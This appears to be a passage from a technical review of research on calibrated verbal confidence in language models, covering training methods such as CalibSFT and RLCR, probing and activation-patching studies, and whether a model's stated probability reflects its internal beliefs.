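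The 2022 training target was GPT-3's accuracy on a whole sub-task, so a wrong answer on an easy sub-task could get a higher target than a correct answer on a hard one. CalibSFT prevents this by giving every correct answer a target above 50% and every wrong answer a target below 50%.

This separation causes a problem if the model can't distinguish its correct answers to a question from its incorrect ones. The model then has no basis for choosing between 80% and 30%, and neither figure is its true chance of being right. The later reinforcement learning can correct this because its reward favors the true probability.

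About 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the same number of examples for each target value, which gave the model practice with the whole scale. They trained it to copy reasoning only from correct answers, but to learn confidence from both correct and incorrect ones.

The next table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones outside the training domain.

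| Training | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best results on every measure, with slightly higher accuracy than RLCR alone. CalibSFT also lowered the average calibration error of four other reinforcement learning methods, both in mathematics and outside it. But even after the combined training, the error was about twice as large outside mathematics as within it. CalibSFT alone made the model worse than before at separating right from wrong answers to general questions, so what the model had learned about its individual answers in mathematics did not carry over.

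### A negative result on Gemma 3 4B

A shortage of low-confidence examples can also ruin supervised training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an attempt to train Google's small Gemma 3 4B model to state how reliably it answers trivia questions. Cacioli pre-registered the experiment, fixing the method and the criteria for success in advance. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers to each question determined its target confidence, between 5% and 95%.

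Under the plan, Gemma was trained only on questions for which its most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets for stated confidence. Gemma stated near-maximum confidence on almost everything both before and after training. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The method failed by the criteria in the plan.

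Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back and trained the original model again. This time the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the improvement did not come merely from practice with the format.

The rescued model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, so both stated confidences were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. Its training targets help explain this, since Gemma had answered 84.6% of the questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points. Cacioli treats the second attempt as exploratory and in need of replication because it was not part of the registered plan.

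### Forecasting real events

Lin and colleagues wanted calibrated confidence partly for claims that nobody can check yet, such as forecasts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (July 2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer had trained by reinforcement learning to predict real events. The model reads news articles, answers an open-ended question about what will happen and states a probability that its answer is right.

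Its forecasts were close to calibrated below 50% but overconfident above that. Events it gave a 93% chance happened 70% of the time, and events it gave a 75% chance happened only 44% of the time. The errors on these confident forecasts were the largest, well above the overall ECE of 0.093, and these are the forecasts a user is most likely to act on.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested the model on two sets of questions that differed in theme and format from its training data. On sports news, its ECE was 0.089, about the same as before. On questions from Al Jazeera's coverage, its ECE rose to 0.178 and its AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.587, which means its confidence separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance.

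## Does a calibrated statement show what the model believes?

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are right. It doesn't show where the stated confidence comes from. This matters because Lin and colleagues wanted verbalized probability to help make models honest. They define an honest model as one that can express everything it represents internally in natural language, without misrepresenting any of it. If such a model were misinformed or had harmful aims, it could tell people, who could then act on the warning.

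They connect this definition to two works from 2021. *Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans and others, covers how to develop and govern AI that does not lie. Paul Christiano's report for the Alignment Research Center, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is about how to get a model to tell people what it knows even when they can't check the answer. Stated confidence is a small case of Christiano's problem, because a model may have information about whether its answer is right but not reveal it by default.

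Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) includes being calibrated among its principles of honesty and asks the company's models to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant. The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

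### Calibration by imitation

Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be calibrated without being honest in their sense, by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. Suppose a model copies a good meteorologist's forecasts. It rains on 70% of the days when the model states a 70% chance of rain, but the model would state the same chance whatever information it had itself about the weather.

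Lin and colleagues thought GPT-3 was unlikely to be copying human confidence, because it was reasonably calibrated on diverse questions after fine-tuning. Its arithmetic abilities also differ so much from a person's that copying would not have worked. But the training labels gave GPT-3's success rate on each kind of question, so it could have learned to predict that rate from the question, without using any information about its own answer. Mielke and colleagues' work on BlenderBot suggests that such predictions can work well, since an unrelated language model predicted the chatbot's errors almost as well as a calibrator that used the chatbot's activations.

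Lin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations of GPT-3's performance. The first was that GPT-3 had merely learned to put its token probabilities into words. Two results count against this explanation. GPT-3's stated confidence did better than the answer logit on Multi-answer, and the two methods' errors were only modestly correlated across sub-tasks on Multiply-divide.

The second possibility was that GPT-3 had learned simple rules, such as giving low confidence to questions with large numbers. To test this, they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for predicting probabilities, to the same training labels using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The table gives scores multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

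| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Verbalized numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Regression on surface features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

Lin and colleagues compared the regression with the words version, which did better on all four scores, though by only 0.7 points in Multi-answer MSE. The numbers version did much better than the regression on Multi-answer, but its MAD on Multiply-divide was slightly worse.

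The regression was also a weak baseline. Its MSE on Multiply-divide was worse than the 15.3 that a constant guess gets. Its training data had no questions about multiplication or prime numbers, so it could not have learned how hard they are for GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on a lot of text about arithmetic and may have learned that multiplication is usually harder than addition. That would help it beat the regression, but it is general knowledge about arithmetic rather than knowledge about a particular answer.

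### The linear probe

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that GPT-3 had useful information before fine-tuning. They took each question together with GPT-3's answer and represented the text as an embedding, which is a list of numbers produced by a model. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the embedding whether the answer was correct. The probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers, so it can succeed only if the information is already fairly accessible in the embedding.

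The results were mixed. On Multiply-divide, the probe's MSE was 14.0, somewhat better than the constant guess. On Multi-answer, its MSE was worse than the regression's. Lin and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

The embeddings also came from a different model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to represent similarity of meaning. Lin and colleagues expected the original GPT-3 to give similar results but did not report a test. Even if the results were similar, the probe would show only that the original GPT-3's embeddings contained the information, not that the model used it to state its confidence.

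The paper's other argument comes from the prompting experiment, in which GPT-3 became nearly as well calibrated after 50 examples as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover only a tiny fraction of the tasks and difficulty levels in CalibratedMath. GPT-3 would have struggled to learn entirely new features from so few examples, so it probably used features it already had. This is plausible, but those features could also have represented which kinds of question are hard.

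### Can a shared label teach a model about one answer?

The training labels make it hard to tell whether a calibrated statement shows what the model believes, because all the answers in a sub-task shared one label. A model that fitted the labels perfectly could ignore the answer and base its confidence only on the kind of question. Early stopping may have preserved some information about individual answers, but the model did not learn it from the labels.

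The MSE could be used to test whether GPT-3's stated confidence carries information about the particular answer. If GPT-3's accuracy on a sub-task is a, stating a for every answer gives an MSE of a(1 − a). For two sub-tasks of equal size, with accuracies of 10% and 70%, this gives MSEs of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15 overall. To get below 0.15, the stated confidence would have to differ between right and wrong answers within a sub-task. Lin and colleagues do not report this comparison, so GPT-3's confidence may have reflected the particular answer or only its accuracy on that kind of question.

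Confidence based on the kind of question can be honest. A student who usually gets long division wrong can sincerely give their latest answer a 20% chance of being right. But if the student has also just noticed a mistake in the working, 20% leaves out something they know. By the 2022 definition, an honest model would have to communicate such knowledge too.

Later methods such as RLCR avoid this weakness in the labels, because they reward the model according to whether each individual answer is right.

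### When a model forms its confidence

Researchers have since studied how stated confidence arises inside models whose activations they can read and change. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model computes its confidence when asked for it or has already computed it before the request. The researchers mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they did not train for calibration.

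In one experiment, Gemma received a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request for its confidence. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If those activations already determine the confidence Gemma states, it must have formed that confidence before reading the request.

In the clearest test, Kumaran and colleagues took the activations at the line break from a case where Gemma had stated low confidence and inserted them into a case where it had stated high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence had much less effect, and swaps at the next token did not shift confidence in this way.

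They also blocked the final position, where Gemma states its confidence, from drawing directly on the question and answer, but this had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, blocking that position from drawing on the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, roughly twice as often as the control. The same block had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

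This is good evidence that Gemma's stated confidence reflects an internal signal that forms just after it answers. The signal also includes more than token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

However, the additional information did not make the stated confidence more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Kumaran and colleagues also found positions where a probe could detect whether the answer was correct, but changing the activations there did not affect the stated confidence. The 2022 probe also detected information without showing that GPT-3 used it.

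### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

Stated confidence may contain information beyond token probability without being any better at predicting correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that this additional information reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer.

The experiment used eight released models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3, without training them for calibration. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

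That gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer in which it stated less than 50% confidence, its stated confidence would perfectly predict which answers it withheld, even if it predicted correctness poorly.

Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This test relies on the assumption that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. That assumption is reasonable for these four models but doubtful for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

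Activations in Gemma 4 31B support the same interpretation. A probe read them just after the model answered, before the model was told it would have to choose whether to stand by its answer. The probe predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

Kumaran concludes that a self-report may track something other than what it appears to describe. A user may read "90%" as the chance that the answer is right, but the number may mostly reflect the model's willingness to give that answer. Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so it does contain some information about truth.

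Whether a model's stated confidence shows what it believes depends on what a belief is. On one common view, believing something partly means being disposed to act on it. A stated probability that predicts which answers the model will stand by would then be a fairly good report of its beliefs, even if those beliefs match the facts poorly.

### A separate signal for accuracy

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that models hold information about their accuracy that their stated confidence barely reflects. The paper studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, again without training them for calibration.

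Miao and Ungar found one direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that tracked how often the model solved a problem over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The two directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity below 0.04), so moving the activations along the confidence direction would barely change their position along the accuracy direction. They conclude that the models have the information they need for calibration but fail to express it.

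This need not conflict with the evidence that Gemma assesses its answers, because Miao and Ungar measured confidence before an attempt, whereas GPT-3 and Gemma stated their confidence after seeing an answer. Miao and Ungar told the model to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it, so it had no answer to assess. They measured accuracy with a separate prompt that never mentioned confidence.

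They also report that when a prompt asks for confidence and a solution together, the two directions point in opposing ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt asked for confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model began to write, so there was no written reasoning to interfere.

They got a stronger practical result by using the accuracy probe to set a target for each problem and then adjusting the model's activations until its stated confidence roughly matched the target. On mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The information from the probe was therefore good enough for calibration, although the models had not been using it that way.

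### What calibration training changes

None of these three studies shows what happens inside a model after calibration training. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did train for calibration, using reinforcement learning on factual questions with a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's.

Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. After training, the model gave only 3.2% of its wrong answers a confidence above 50%. A simpler method, rescaling the untrained model's confidence, still left more than half of its wrong answers above 50%. The trained model had therefore not simply learned to state lower numbers for every answer.

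Guo and colleagues then compared the model's internal representations before and after training, at the point where it writes its confidence. Their similarity measure, which equals 1 when the representations have the same geometry, stayed close to 1 in every layer. When they instead trained the model to flag uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, the later layers changed considerably, so the measure could detect a larger change.

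They conclude that confidence training sharpened a signal the model already had. This fits what Lin and colleagues suspected about GPT-3, and it is better evidence because it comes from the trained model itself. But it doesn't establish what the signal measured. Training widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, but a model could produce part of that gap by recognizing hard questions, without assessing its particular answer.

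### Calibrated and faithful are different

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, set a different goal. They call a statement faithful if its confidence matches the model's own variability. To measure this, they ask the model the same question many times and calculate

confidence in a claim = 1 − share of sampled answers that contradict it.

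This handles some cases that defeat token probabilities. If a model is asked for a number smaller than 621 and answers 518 one time and 37 the next, the two answers don't contradict each other, so neither lowers the confidence in the other.

To train for faithfulness, Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the answers agreed, and added a matching phrase, such as "it is very likely that". They then fine-tuned the model on these hedged answers, without using the correct answers. A score of 1 means the hedges are perfectly faithful, and 0.5 means they are unrelated to how much the model's answers vary. Fine-tuning raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express uncertainty, without fine-tuning, raised the score only to 0.58.

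A statement of confidence can be faithful to the variability of a model's answers but poorly calibrated if the model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions several times each, never changes its answer to any of them, and gets 60 right. A faithful model would state 100% confidence in every answer. Stating 60% for every answer would be calibrated but would not match the model's variability. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

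The variability of a model's answers is only a proxy for its belief. A model might repeat the same mistake every time while its activations contain signs that the answer is wrong. The accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found suggests this is possible. A stated confidence of "100%" would then be faithful to the model's consistent answers but leave out something the model represents, so it would not meet the 2022 definition of honesty.

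The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that the same trained model may also switch between the two kinds of statement. On familiar questions, a stated 70% would then mean roughly that such answers are right 70% of the time. On unfamiliar questions, it would mean roughly that the model would give the same answer about 70% of the time, and the user could not tell from the number alone which meaning applied.
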